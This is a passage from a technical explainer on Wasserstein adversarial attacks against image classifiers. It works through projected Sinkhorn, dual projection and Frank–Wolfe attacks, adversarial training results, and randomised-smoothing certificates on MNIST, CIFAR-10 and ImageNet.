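For the β update, s = (1.231, 0.769). The argument of W for the first pixel is 2 × exp(1.1) × 1.231 = 7.40, and W(7.40) = 1.558, because 1.558 × exp(1.558) = 7.40. So β₁ = 1.1 − 1.558 = −0.458 and z₁ = 1.558/2 = 0.779. The same calculation for the second pixel gives β₂ = −0.272 and z₂ = 0.586. The two pixels now sum to 1.365, which is far too bright, and the next α update will reduce the total.

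Changing the columns also raised the plan's cost to 0.392. Since every cost here is 0 or 1, the Newton step adds (0.392 − 0.1)/0.392 = 0.745 to ψ. The factor that shrinks each move between the pixels falls from exp(−1) = 0.37 to exp(−1.745) = 0.17, and the second round begins.

| Round | z₁ | z₂ | Total brightness | Cost of the plan | New ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 | 0.586 | 1.365 | 0.392 | 1.75 |
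| 2 | 0.725 | 0.454 | 1.179 | 0.205 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.702 | 0.381 | 1.083 | 0.130 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.691 | 0.346 | 1.038 | 0.105 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 0.333 | 1.018 | 0.100 | 2.53 |
| Limit | 0.674 | 0.326 | 1 | 0.100 | 2.51 |

The cost settles within five rounds, while the total brightness is still 1.8% too high. In the limit, the plan moves 0.088 of the mass forward and 0.012 back. This uses the whole budget of 0.1, but the two flows partly cancel, so the net shift is only 0.076. The result is a valid image inside the ball, but the exact answer lies at the edge. With λ = 10, the limit is (0.651, 0.349), which is almost exact. On real images, the shortfall greatly affected the strength of the attack.

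The table also shows why the loop must not stop too early. After two rounds, the image would be 18% too bright and the plan would have twice the permitted cost. According to Wu, Wong and colleagues stopped the loop when g changed by no more than about one part in ten thousand between rounds. This rule doesn't directly check the budget or the total brightness, and Hu and colleagues later added tests for both.

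### What it costs

Most of the computation in each round goes into multiplying the middle matrix by a list of row or column multipliers. This takes on the order of n² operations with a full matrix. Local transport in a k-by-k square reduces that to the order of nk², which grows in proportion to the number of pixels for a fixed k. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a 5-by-5 square leaves fewer than four million entries in the plan.

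These counts treat each Lambert W evaluation as one operation, but the code computes W with Halley's method, which repeatedly refines a guess. Wu found that computing W took 26% of the time in each round on MNIST, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet.

The number of rounds is harder to predict. Wu and colleagues list the convergence rate of projected Sinkhorn as unknown. With the original settings, they found that each projection took an average of 80 to 92 rounds on MNIST, depending on the radius, and 33 on CIFAR-10. The public code, *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), allows 50 rounds per projection by default, so a 200-step attack on one image needs at most 10,000 rounds. Graphics processors can work on many images at once, and Hu and colleagues attacked the whole MNIST test set this way in 34 minutes on a single processor.

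A larger λ brings the projection closer to the exact one, but Wu and colleagues had numerical failures on MNIST when they raised λ from 1,000 to 2,000. The term exp(λwⱼ) in the β update is one that can grow too large for the computer to store.

### The 2019 attacks

Wong and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network that classified 98.9% of MNIST digits correctly and a deeper residual network that reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10. They used 5-by-5 local transport, a step size of 0.1, and a λ of 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

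The attack increased the radius ε as it ran. On MNIST, ε started at 0.3 and grew by 10% every ten steps until the network made a mistake or the attack had taken 200 steps, by which time ε was about 2. On CIFAR-10, it started at 0.001 and grew by 17% every ten steps, for up to 400 steps and a final radius of 0.53. Recording the radius at which each image first fooled the network gives an accuracy for every radius from a single run. However, the attack has also taken more steps by the time it reaches a larger radius, about 60 for ε = 0.5 on MNIST and about 130 for ε = 1.

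On MNIST, half of the attacks succeeded by ε = 0.5, and by ε = 1 the network's accuracy had fallen to 4%. A radius of 1 also allows the whole digit to shift by one pixel, but in Hu and colleagues' tests a shift of about that size barely lowered a standard network's accuracy. The attack does much more damage because it searches for the most harmful movement of the same average length.

The CIFAR-10 network was far more fragile. At ε = 0.1, its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3%.

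Wong and colleagues also attacked networks that had defences. One MNIST network rounded every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Others were trained with a method that certifies a network against small ℓ∞ changes. The rest were adversarially trained with the projected Sinkhorn attack itself. The table gives the percentage accuracies from the public code's summary.

| Network | MNIST: unaltered | MNIST: ε = 1 | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: ε = 0.1 |
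|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99 | 4 | 95 | 3 |
| Pixels rounded to black or white | 99 | 14 | not tested | not tested |
| Certified against ℓ∞ changes | 98 | 48 | 66 | 61 |
| Adversarially trained | 97 | 86 | 81 | 76 |

Rounding each pixel to black or white is a good defence against faint ℓ∞ noise, since a small change rarely moves a pixel across the threshold. It gave little protection against the Sinkhorn-based attack because transport can move enough mass onto one pixel to turn it from black to white.

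The ℓ∞ certificates don't cover the pixel-mass ball at these radii, yet the certified networks resisted this attack much better than the standard ones. On CIFAR-10, the certified and adversarially trained networks each lost only 5 points of accuracy, so the 15-point gap between them under attack was already present on unaltered images. On MNIST, where the radius was ten times as large, training on the attack's threat model mattered more, and the adversarially trained network was 38 points more accurate under attack than the certified one.

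For adversarial training, Wong and colleagues again let the radius vary from image to image. On MNIST, each attack started at ε = 0.1, multiplied the radius by 1.4 every five steps, and stopped when it succeeded or after 50 steps, at a radius of about 2.1. On CIFAR-10, the radius started at 0.01 and grew by a factor of 1.5, to at most 0.38. The network therefore trained on images that were easy to attack at small radii and on more resistant ones at larger radii. Each training image required up to 50 gradient steps, each with its own Sinkhorn projection.

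The low figures in the table are more reliable than the high ones. Each success against a standard network produced an actual misclassified image, and this attack rarely exceeded its budget, so a better attack could only lower the 3% and 4%. The 76% and 86% are the shares of images on which one approximate attack failed, and within a year stronger attacks had sharply reduced the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks.

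## How much stronger did later attacks become?

Two papers from 2020 showed that the first attack, by Wong and colleagues, had searched only a small part of the pixel-mass ball. That attack needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. Wu and colleagues reduced the same network's accuracy to 3.4% with a radius of 0.005, a twentieth as large. Hu and colleagues kept the Sinkhorn projection but changed the gradient step, and their attack broke the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist the original one.

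### Why the first attack was weak

Wu and colleagues tested the projection on its own. They drew two random 20-by-20 images at a W₁ distance of 0.797 and used projected Sinkhorn to project one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would be on the edge of the ball, at a distance of 0.500, but projected Sinkhorn gave 0.267. Weakening the regularisation increased the distance only to 0.402 and then 0.437, while the number of rounds rose from 28 to 205. Weakening it further made the calculation fail.

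They then repeated the test with a radius of 1. Both images were now inside the ball, so the projection should have changed nothing. Projected Sinkhorn still pulled the image inwards, to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

The entropy term causes this error. When the image after the gradient step is close to the original, the squared distance that the projection should minimise is almost zero, and the entropy term dominates. That term also grows with the number of pixels, so larger images need a larger λ.

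The two-pixel image x = (0.75, 0.25), with a budget of 0.1 and λ = 2, shows the effect on PGD. The first projection left the image at (0.674, 0.326), a net shift of 0.076. If the next gradient step moves another 0.01, to (0.664, 0.336), the image is still inside the ball, so an exact projection would keep it there. Projected Sinkhorn instead returns (0.693, 0.307), a net shift of 0.057, which is smaller than before the step. If the attacker keeps taking steps of 0.01, the net shift settles at 0.053, about half the budget. With steps of 0.2, it settles at 0.086.

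Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern on real networks. With small steps, the Sinkhorn-based attack barely lowered accuracy. Steps of 0.1 or 1 worked better but made the loss fluctuate, and steps of 1 often caused numerical overflow. On 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, the attack moved images an average distance of only 0.110 from the originals, compared with 0.493 for PGD with an exact projection.

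### A better gradient step

Hu and colleagues first changed the projection so that no pixel could be brighter than white, which removed the need for clamping. On the normalised scale, white has the value r = 1/‖x‖₁. The new constraint zⱼ ≤ r adds one dual variable φⱼ per pixel, and the projected image becomes z = w − (β + φ)/λ. If a pixel is below the limit, φⱼ is zero and the β update still uses the Lambert W function. If it is at the limit, the mass arriving there must equal r, so the update reduces to the ordinary Sinkhorn column step.

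The extra constraint raised the time for an attack on the MNIST test set from 34 minutes to 78. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous PGD step cut this to 38 minutes. Hu and colleagues also let the loop stop only when the transport plan's cost was at most about 1% above the limit and the total brightness was within 1% of the correct value.

These changes kept the images inside the ball but did not strengthen the attack. The average radius needed to fool a standard MNIST network rose from 0.443 to 0.460, and it fell to 0.135 only when Hu and colleagues also changed the gradient step.

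Hu and colleagues took much larger steps than Wong and colleagues. Wong and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.1 per step, on a scale where white is 1. Hu and colleagues allowed a change of up to 6% of the image's total brightness, which is 6 on the same scale for a digit whose pixels sum to 100. They also followed the gradient, which is the steepest direction in the ℓ2 norm, instead of using only its signs. A sign step changes pixels that hardly affect the loss by the same amount as the most influential ones, so the projection uses part of the allowed perturbation on moves that make little difference.

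The table shows the two changes separately. It gives the percentage accuracy of the networks that Wong and colleagues adversarially trained, with radii multiplied by the number of pixels.

| Network and attack | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: original attack | 100 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 71 |
| MNIST: larger steps | 94 | 88 | 69 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST: larger steps along the gradient | 68 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
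| CIFAR-10: original attack | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10: larger steps | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: larger steps along the gradient | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

At large radii, the longer steps account for nearly all of the improvement. At small radii the direction matters more, especially on MNIST. At a scaled radius of 100 on that dataset, longer steps alone lowered accuracy from 94% to 88%, and the new direction lowered it to 39%. The MNIST figures can't cover the whole test set, because this network classifies only 97% of unaltered digits correctly and the table has an entry of 100%.

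### Optimising the transport plan

Wu and colleagues replaced the Sinkhorn projection altogether. Their attacker searches over transport plans and obtains the image by adding up each column of the plan:

maximise L(z), where zⱼ = Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ,
subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ δ, and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The image x is not normalised here, so the budget is δ = ε‖x‖₁. The plan can still produce the same images, but the constraints are simpler because the columns no longer have to match a separate unknown image and the rows affect each other only through the shared budget.

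Raising any entry in column j brightens pixel j by the same amount, so every entry in that column has the same gradient as the pixel. A PGD step adds a multiple of this gradient to the plan. The resulting table, G, usually breaks the constraints. The projection then finds the allowed plan with the smallest sum of squared differences from G.

*Dual projection* penalizes each unit of transport cost by ψ. For a fixed ψ, the solver handles each row separately, finding the non-negative numbers that sum to xᵢ and are closest to Gᵢⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ. It adds the same constant to every entry of the row and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the constant so that the row sums to xᵢ. Sorting the entries makes this constant easy to find.

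The only remaining unknown is ψ, the multiplier on transport cost. Raising ψ never increases the plan's transport cost, so the solver can find ψ by bisection. It starts with an interval from zero to a value high enough that no mass moves, and tries the midpoint. If the plan's transport cost exceeds the limit, the solver keeps the upper half of the interval, and otherwise the lower half. Wu and colleagues scaled the gradients so that the interval was usually two or three units wide, and 15 halvings then located ψ to about four decimal places.

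The two-pixel image takes only a few lines. The plan starts with 0.75 and 0.25 on the diagonal. Suppose the gradient step lowers the first column by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2:

G = (0.55, 0.20)
(−0.20, 0.45).

With ψ = 0, the first row already sums to 0.75 and the second becomes (0, 0.25). This plan has a transport cost of 0.2, twice the budget. The upper limit for ψ is 1.85, so bisection tries 0.925, 0.463, 0.231, 0.116, 0.173 and 0.202, with costs of 0, 0, 0.084, 0.142, 0.113 and 0.099. The values converge to ψ = 0.2, where the first row is (0.65, 0.10) and the cost is exactly 0.1. The new image is (0.65, 0.35), on the edge of the ball, which projected Sinkhorn did not reach.

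Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which projects alternately onto the set of transport plans with the right row sums and the set of plans within the budget. It converged too slowly to use in an attack.

### Frank–Wolfe

Their other attack avoids projection. The *Frank–Wolfe* method treats the loss as linear around the current plan, finds the allowed plan Π̂ that would raise this linear approximation most, and moves part of the way towards it:

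Π_new = (1 − η)Π + ηΠ̂, with η = 2/(t + 1) at step t.

An average of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the attack never leaves the ball. The formula for η removes the need to tune a step size.

Finding Π̂ is a linear program. For a given multiplier ψ on the transport cost, the mass at pixel i should go to the pixel j that maximizes gⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient at pixel j. Ties make this rule unreliable. In an example from Wu and colleagues, all the mass starts at the first of two pixels, the transport cost is 1 per unit of mass moved, and the budget is 0.5. The gradient is −1 at the first pixel and +1 at the second, so the best plan moves half the mass. At the correct multiplier, ψ = 2, staying and moving both score −1. Every split is then equally good under the rule, so a tiny rounding error can select a plan that moves all the mass and uses twice the budget.

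Entropic regularisation removes the ties by giving each destination a share of the mass:

Π̂ᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp((gⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp((gₖ − ψCᵢₖ)/γ).

In the example, this sends exactly half the mass to each pixel. A rounding error much smaller than γ hardly changes the split. Bisection again finds ψ.

The entropy term does much less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn. Wu and colleagues scale the largest gradient entry to 1 and set γ to 0.001, so the linear term remains far larger than the entropy term. The squared distance in projected Sinkhorn has no fixed scale and can shrink almost to zero.

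| Inner solver | Operations per round, full plan | With a k-by-k square | Convergence | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | n² | nk² | Rate unknown | Approximate |
| Dual projection | n² log n | nk² log k | Linear | Exact |
| Regularised linear step | n² | nk² | Linear | Approximate |

"Linear" means that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, just as the bisection interval halves. This rate applies to the inner solver, not the whole attack. A network's loss has many peaks, so PGD may stop at a local maximum even with an exact projection.

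In practice, both new solvers took 15 rounds, far fewer than projected Sinkhorn. Each round of dual projection was also five to seven times faster than a round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. The linear step was two to three times faster than dual projection. These ratios depend on the hardware. On another graphics processor, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round than dual projection on ImageNet.

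### How far accuracy fell

Wu and colleagues made projected Sinkhorn stronger by using larger values of λ than Wong and colleagues had. The table uses the largest value that worked on each dataset. All figures are percentage accuracies on standard networks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 | ImageNet, ε = 0.001 | ImageNet, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
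| None | 98.9 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 72 | 72 |
| PGD, projected Sinkhorn | 95.2 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 67.5 | 2.2 | 33.5 | 3.7 | 10 | 7 |
| PGD, dual projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 9 | 7 |
| PGD, dual projection, pixels may exceed white | 42.6 | 0.4 | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.005, the attacker can move half a percent of an image's brightness by one pixel. With Wong and colleagues' λ, projected Sinkhorn left the CIFAR-10 network 85.7% accurate at this radius, so better tuning explains only a small part of the fall to 3.4%.

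Wu and colleagues were the first to produce Wasserstein adversarial examples on ImageNet, but they tested only 100 images. The ImageNet results for Sinkhorn include fractions of a percent, which 100 images can't produce, so the attacks may not all have been tested on the same images. The difference of more than 30 percentage points at ε = 0.005 is still too large for this to change the ranking.

The last row of the table shows the effect of ignoring the maximum pixel value. To enforce the maximum, Wu and colleagues limit every column sum, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each pixel, and alternate between bisection on ψ and gradient steps on the new multipliers. A few hundred alternations give adequate precision, but this is too slow to repeat throughout the attack, so they apply the correction only at the end. The Sinkhorn results have no such correction, which favours the older attack.

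The late correction sometimes fails badly. When Wu and colleagues used Frank–Wolfe against the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained, accuracy after correction rose from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Without the correction, accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

### Retrained networks

The stronger attacks also changed the conclusions about adversarial training. Wu and colleagues trained new networks on Frank–Wolfe examples, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their three attacks, with the range correction applied to the two new attacks.

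| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 3.4 |
| Wong and colleagues: projected Sinkhorn | 1.1 | 0.6 | 72.4 | 41.2 |
| Wu and colleagues: Frank–Wolfe | 92.5 | 59.7 | 76.8 | 56.8 |

On MNIST, a network trained against projected Sinkhorn kept 86.5% accuracy under that attack at ε = 0.5, but later attacks fooled it far more easily at ε = 0.1 than they fooled an undefended network. Training had made it resistant to the perturbations that projected Sinkhorn finds, but not to all perturbations in the Wasserstein ball.

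On CIFAR-10 the older training did help, and the newer training added another 15.6 points. Some of this gain may come from the choice of radius. Wong and colleagues trained only at radii larger than the test radius, while Wu and colleagues trained at exactly 0.005. Their training also collapsed on MNIST when they raised the radius to 0.4 or 0.5.

Hu and colleagues also trained networks against their own attack. At a scaled radius of 100, these networks kept 81% accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% and 20% for the networks of Wong and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 results at larger radii are suspicious, because accuracy fell to 43% at a scaled radius of 200 and stayed there at 400, 800 and 1,600. An eightfold increase in the radius should give an attacker many new options, so the attack was probably failing to use them.

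The two groups did not compare their attacks directly, but both attacked the same two MNIST networks. On the standard network, the attacks look about equally strong. Hu and colleagues needed an average radius of 0.135, and interpolating between Wu and colleagues' accuracies gives about 0.13. On the network trained by Wong and colleagues, Hu and colleagues' attack left 39% accuracy at a radius of about 0.13, while dual projection left 1.1% at 0.1. Training on Sinkhorn-projected images may have made that network somewhat resistant to every attack that uses a Sinkhorn projection.

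### Do the changes follow the image's shapes?

The shapes that Wong and colleagues saw in their attack's perturbations could come from the Wasserstein ball or, as Wu and colleagues argue, from the entropy term. Strong entropy regularisation makes each pixel spread its mass evenly over its neighbours. In a flat region, each pixel receives as much mass as it loses, so nothing changes. At an edge, more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than back, so the perturbation follows the outline regardless of which pixels matter to the network.

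Wu and colleagues made the outlines reappear by raising γ in the Frank–Wolfe attack from 0.001 to as much as 10. They showed this in example images and did not measure it over a dataset, but the evidence is persuasive because the Wasserstein ball stayed the same. Spreading a perturbation along every edge also wastes budget, which is consistent with projected Sinkhorn being a weak attack.

The threat model explains part of the resemblance. An attack can move mass only from pixels that have some, and local transport keeps that mass nearby, so on a black MNIST background every change falls on or near the digit. Subramanyam likewise found the largest changes in the foreground and suggested that this was because the foreground is brighter. But in a photograph almost every pixel has mass to move, so this constraint doesn't make the changes trace outlines.

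### Attacks since 2020

As of late 2026, PGD with dual projection still appears to be the strongest attack tested on the pixel-mass ball. It has had few competitors, and no one has shown that it finds the worst image in the ball.

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, aimed for speed. They describe a change to an image by the amount of mass that flows between each pair of neighbouring pixels, an idea they took from Levine and Feizi. For an MNIST digit, this requires 1,512 variables, compared with 614,656 for a full transport plan. If distance is measured in horizontal and vertical steps, W₁ is the smallest total flow that produces the change, so the attacker can run PGD on the flows and project onto an ℓ1 ball. In first experiments, which were not thorough, the attack was about 160 times faster than that of Wong and colleagues,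 but its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large.

Subramanyam's attack produced lower accuracies than most. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of the network trained by Wong and colleagues to 0.67% and that of the network trained by Hu and colleagues to zero. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracies of their networks to zero and 4.66%, respectively. It took 3.2 minutes to attack MNIST, while the attack by Hu and colleagues took 43 minutes on the same hardware. But its unbalanced transport allows brightness to change, and dimming alone had already fooled one of these networks. Subramanyam also did not compare it with the attacks of Wu and colleagues, so the results do not show that it is stronger on the same ball.

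Later evaluators have used dual projection as a test. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) applies it to CIFAR-10 networks trained only against ℓp attacks, and counts an image as correct only if the network also withstands the attack used in training. Resistance to ordinary pixel changes carried over in part to small movements of mass. A network trained against ℓ2 changes kept 45.8% accuracy at ε = 0.007 and 31.8% at 0.01, while one trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 26.0% and 16.6% at the same values. Adding a penalty on how much the outputs vary under perturbation raised the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy at 0.01 to 47.6%.

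More recent work has mostly applied the Wasserstein distance to problems other than attacks on individual images. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts Wasserstein PGD to one-dimensional signals and adds a two-step projection. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) and *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) shift the data distribution instead of the brightness within an image, so their results concern the distributional ball.

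## Can a classifier be certified against moved pixel mass?

A classifier can be certified against moved pixel mass, but so far only for very small movements. A certificate also holds against attacks not yet invented, unlike an accuracy measured under one attack. On MNIST, the first certificate for the pixel-mass ball guarantees the correct label for half of the test digits up to a radius of 0.0132, about an eighth of the smallest radius at which Wu and colleagues attacked MNIST networks.

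### Why pixel intervals fail

Wong and colleagues tried to extend an existing certificate for ℓp balls to the Wasserstein ball. One step carried over easily, because a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can maximise a linear function over the Wasserstein ball, as the method requires. But the method also requires limits on the input to every ReLU, because a ReLU behaves differently for negative and positive inputs. To find these limits with little computation, it gives each pixel an interval of possible values and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer.

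In a digit whose pixels sum to 100, a white pixel holds 0.01 of the mass. Moving all of it to a neighbouring pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, so at ε = 0.01 the attacker can empty any one pixel, and every pixel's interval reaches down to zero. Together, the intervals therefore include a completely black image, which is far outside the Wasserstein ball because the attacker can empty only one white pixel. The intervals around every digit include this image, whatever the digit's label, so no network could pass the test for all of them.

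Interval bounds treat each pixel separately, so they don't account for the budget that all the pixels share. Suppose a unit in the network adds up the brightness of the left half of the image, which holds 0.5 of the mass. With a budget of 0.01, at most 0.01 of the mass can cross the middle, so the sum stays between 0.49 and 0.51. The interval calculation puts the sum's lower limit at zero because it allows every pixel in that half to lose all its mass at once.

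Wong and colleagues expected the same difficulty with ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks, which can also change a few pixels completely. They left open whether an efficient certificate could avoid using intervals.

### Guarantees from a vote

Levine and Feizi avoided intervals by using *randomised smoothing*. The classifier makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each, and returns the most common label. If two images are close, their noisy copies have nearly the same distribution, so the share of copies given each label must also be close. This holds for any network, however deep, because the argument depends only on the noise.

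Laplace noise suits ℓ1 distance. Its density at t is proportional to exp(−√2|t|/σ), where σ is the standard deviation. If we add independent Laplace noise to each number in a list, shifting the original list by an ℓ1 distance of r changes the density of the noisy list at any point by a factor of at most exp(√2r/σ). The probability of any label therefore changes by at most the same factor.

In the worst case, the winning label's share shrinks by a factor of exp(√2r/σ) while a rival's grows by the same factor. The winner therefore keeps its lead if its share was at least exp(2√2r/σ) times the rival's. Lécuyer and colleagues had published this bound in 2019, but Levine and Feizi needed a way to apply it to transport.

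### Flows along a row of pixels

In a single row of pixels, mass has only one route between any two places. Let δᵢ be the net amount that crosses from pixel i to pixel i + 1, with a negative value for leftward movement. Everything that leaves the first i pixels must cross that boundary, so

δᵢ = (x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (x′₁ + … + x′ᵢ).

Only one flow turns x into x′, and it is the difference of their cumulative sums. Each unit of flow travels one pixel, so the sum of the absolute flows equals W₁.

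For the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.4, 0), the first two cumulative sums are 0.6 and 1. For the target (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), they are 0.5 and 0.9. The flows are the differences between these sums, 0.1 and 0.1, and their total of 0.2 equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two images.

Levine and Feizi then describe every image by its flow from a fixed reference. If the reference is (1, 0, 0), the first image becomes (0.4, 0) and the second becomes (0.5, 0.1). The ℓ1 distance between these flows is again 0.2. In these coordinates, a transport attack is an ordinary ℓ1 attack, so the Laplace bound applies directly.

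### From a row to an image

On a two-dimensional grid, mass flows between horizontal and vertical neighbours, and many different flows produce the same change. For example, an attacker could send 0.1 of the mass around a square of four pixels and back to its start, which adds 0.4 to the total flow without changing the image. Ling and Okada proved in 2007 that the smallest total flow equals W₁ if distance is measured in horizontal and vertical steps, since any longer move can be split into single steps.

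The certificate still holds even though many flows lead to the same image. For any flow from the reference to the original image, at least one flow from the reference to the attacked image lies at an ℓ1 distance of exactly W₁ from it. The Laplace bound applies to that flow, which is enough because every flow to the attacked image gives the same votes.

When it runs, the classifier draws a number from a Laplace distribution for each pair of neighbouring pixels, adds it to one pixel and subtracts it from the other. It doesn't need a reference image or a transport solver. The noisy copies can contain negative pixel values, which is harmless because Levine and Feizi trained the network on copies with the same noise. Dimming a whole greyscale image has no effect because the classifier normalises the image first.

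### How large the certified radius can be

Let p be the winning label's share of the votes. No single rival can have more than 1 − p, so the label is safe within a grid distance of r if p ≥ exp(2√2r/σ)(1 − p). Setting r = √2ρ converts this to a straight-line radius ρ. The condition becomes p ≥ exp(4ρ/σ)(1 − p), and solving for the radius gives

ρ = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0025 × ln 99, or about 0.0115.

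The true p is unknown, so Levine and Feizi estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, that limit is 0.9997, which caps the radius at about 0.020 for σ = 0.01. A million unanimous votes would raise the cap to 0.032, because the radius grows with the logarithm of the number of votes. Certifying a radius of 0.1 at this noise level would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ copies per image.

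More noise raises the cap but makes the network less accurate. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST for noise added to flows and for noise added to each pixel separately. Accuracies are percentages, and the median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| σ | Flow noise: one copy | Flow noise: vote | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: one copy | Pixel noise: vote | Pixel noise: median radius |
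|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 0.0101 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 0.0132 | 89.3 | 97.4 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 79.7 | 94.0 | 0.0095 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 43.7 | 74.2 | 0 | 33.8 | 61.4 | 0 |

At σ = 0.005, the median radius for flow noise equals the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify, so at least half of the digits probably had unanimous votes. The number of votes, rather than the network, limits the certificate at this noise level. At σ = 0.05, the vote is still right for 74% of digits, but the median radius is zero because the formula gives a positive radius only when one label takes more than half the votes.

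At the best median, 0.0132, an attacker can move the brightness of 1.3 white pixels by one pixel in a digit whose pixel values sum to 100.

The radii on CIFAR-10 are far smaller. The best median radius is 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002. At that setting, the vote classifies 77.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for a standard network. If the 3,072 colour values in an image average 0.5, this radius covers moving about a third of one fully bright value by one pixel. The smallest radius Wu and colleagues used to attack CIFAR-10 networks is more than four times as large.

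### Why flow noise does less harm than pixel noise

Pixel noise can also give a Wasserstein certificate, because a W₁ radius of ρ limits the ℓ1 change to 2ρ. For the same σ and votes, this certificate is smaller than the flow certificate by a factor of √2. The measured gap is wider, with a best median radius of 0.0132 for flow noise and 0.0062 for pixel noise, a ratio of about 2.1.

The rest of the gap arises because flow noise disrupts the network less than pixel noise does. Levine and Feizi explain this with a k by k patch of pixels whose total brightness the network uses, for example, to detect part of a digit. Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to that total, so its variance is k²σ². Flow noise between two pixels inside the patch cancels, because one pixel gains what the other loses. Only the 4k flows across the patch's boundary change the total, so its variance is 4kσ².

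For a 10-by-10 patch, the variance of the total mass is 100σ² with pixel noise and 40σ² with flow noise. Flow noise gives a lower variance only for k-by-k patches with k greater than 4. For a single pixel, its variance is four times that of pixel noise, because mass flows across all four sides. At σ = 0.01, the flow noise on each interior pixel has a standard deviation of 0.02, twice the brightness of a white pixel in a typical digit. The network still labels 95% of single noisy copies correctly, which suggests that it relies on larger regions.

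### The gap between certificates and attacks

Levine and Feizi also ran the attack by Wong and colleagues against the smoothed classifier. Counting votes gives no useful gradient, so at each step they averaged the network's label probabilities over 128 noisy copies of the image and followed the gradient of that average. They then checked the result with a vote over 10,000 noisy copies and counted abstentions as successful attacks.

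On MNIST, the smoothed classifier withstood the attack up to a median radius about a hundred times its median certified radius. It resisted the attack better than the standard network, the network with black-or-white pixels and the one certified against ℓ∞ changes. It also beat the adversarially trained network at small radii, but not at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was more robust than the smoothed classifier.

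The true robust radius lies between the certified radius and the attack radius, which differ by a factor of a hundred. Part of this gap exists because the attack is weak, since Hu and colleagues later fooled a standard MNIST network at less than a third of the radius this attack needed. A similar improvement against the smoothed classifier would still leave the attack radius about thirty times the certified one.

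Part of the gap comes from the bound. It assumes that the winner's share shrinks by the maximum factor while a rival's share grows by the maximum factor. But the shares must add up to 1. If the rivals together start with 1 − p, their total can grow to at most exp(2ρ/σ)(1 − p), and the winner is safe as long as that is below one half. This gives

ρ = (σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves the general ℓ1 version of this bound and shows it is tight for Laplace noise. Applying this version to the same votes on MNIST raises the median radius from 0.0132 to about 0.023 and the cap from 0.020 to 0.037, without retraining.

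Uniform noise might help more. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares older certificates for ordinary ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, the bound that Levine and Feizi used certifies 33.2% of images, the tight Laplace bound 38.8% and a bound for uniform noise 59.4%. The proof for uniform noise should also apply to flows, but no one appears to have tested it on them.

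*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removed the sampling error for ordinary images. Its method splits the range of pixel values at a threshold and replaces each value with the midpoint of its part. Image files store a limited set of values, so the classifier can try every threshold that matters instead of sampling. The method does not extend easily to two-dimensional flows, because the flow certificate requires flows that produce the same image to receive equal votes. Without noise added to the input, their votes could differ.

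### Certifying the network directly

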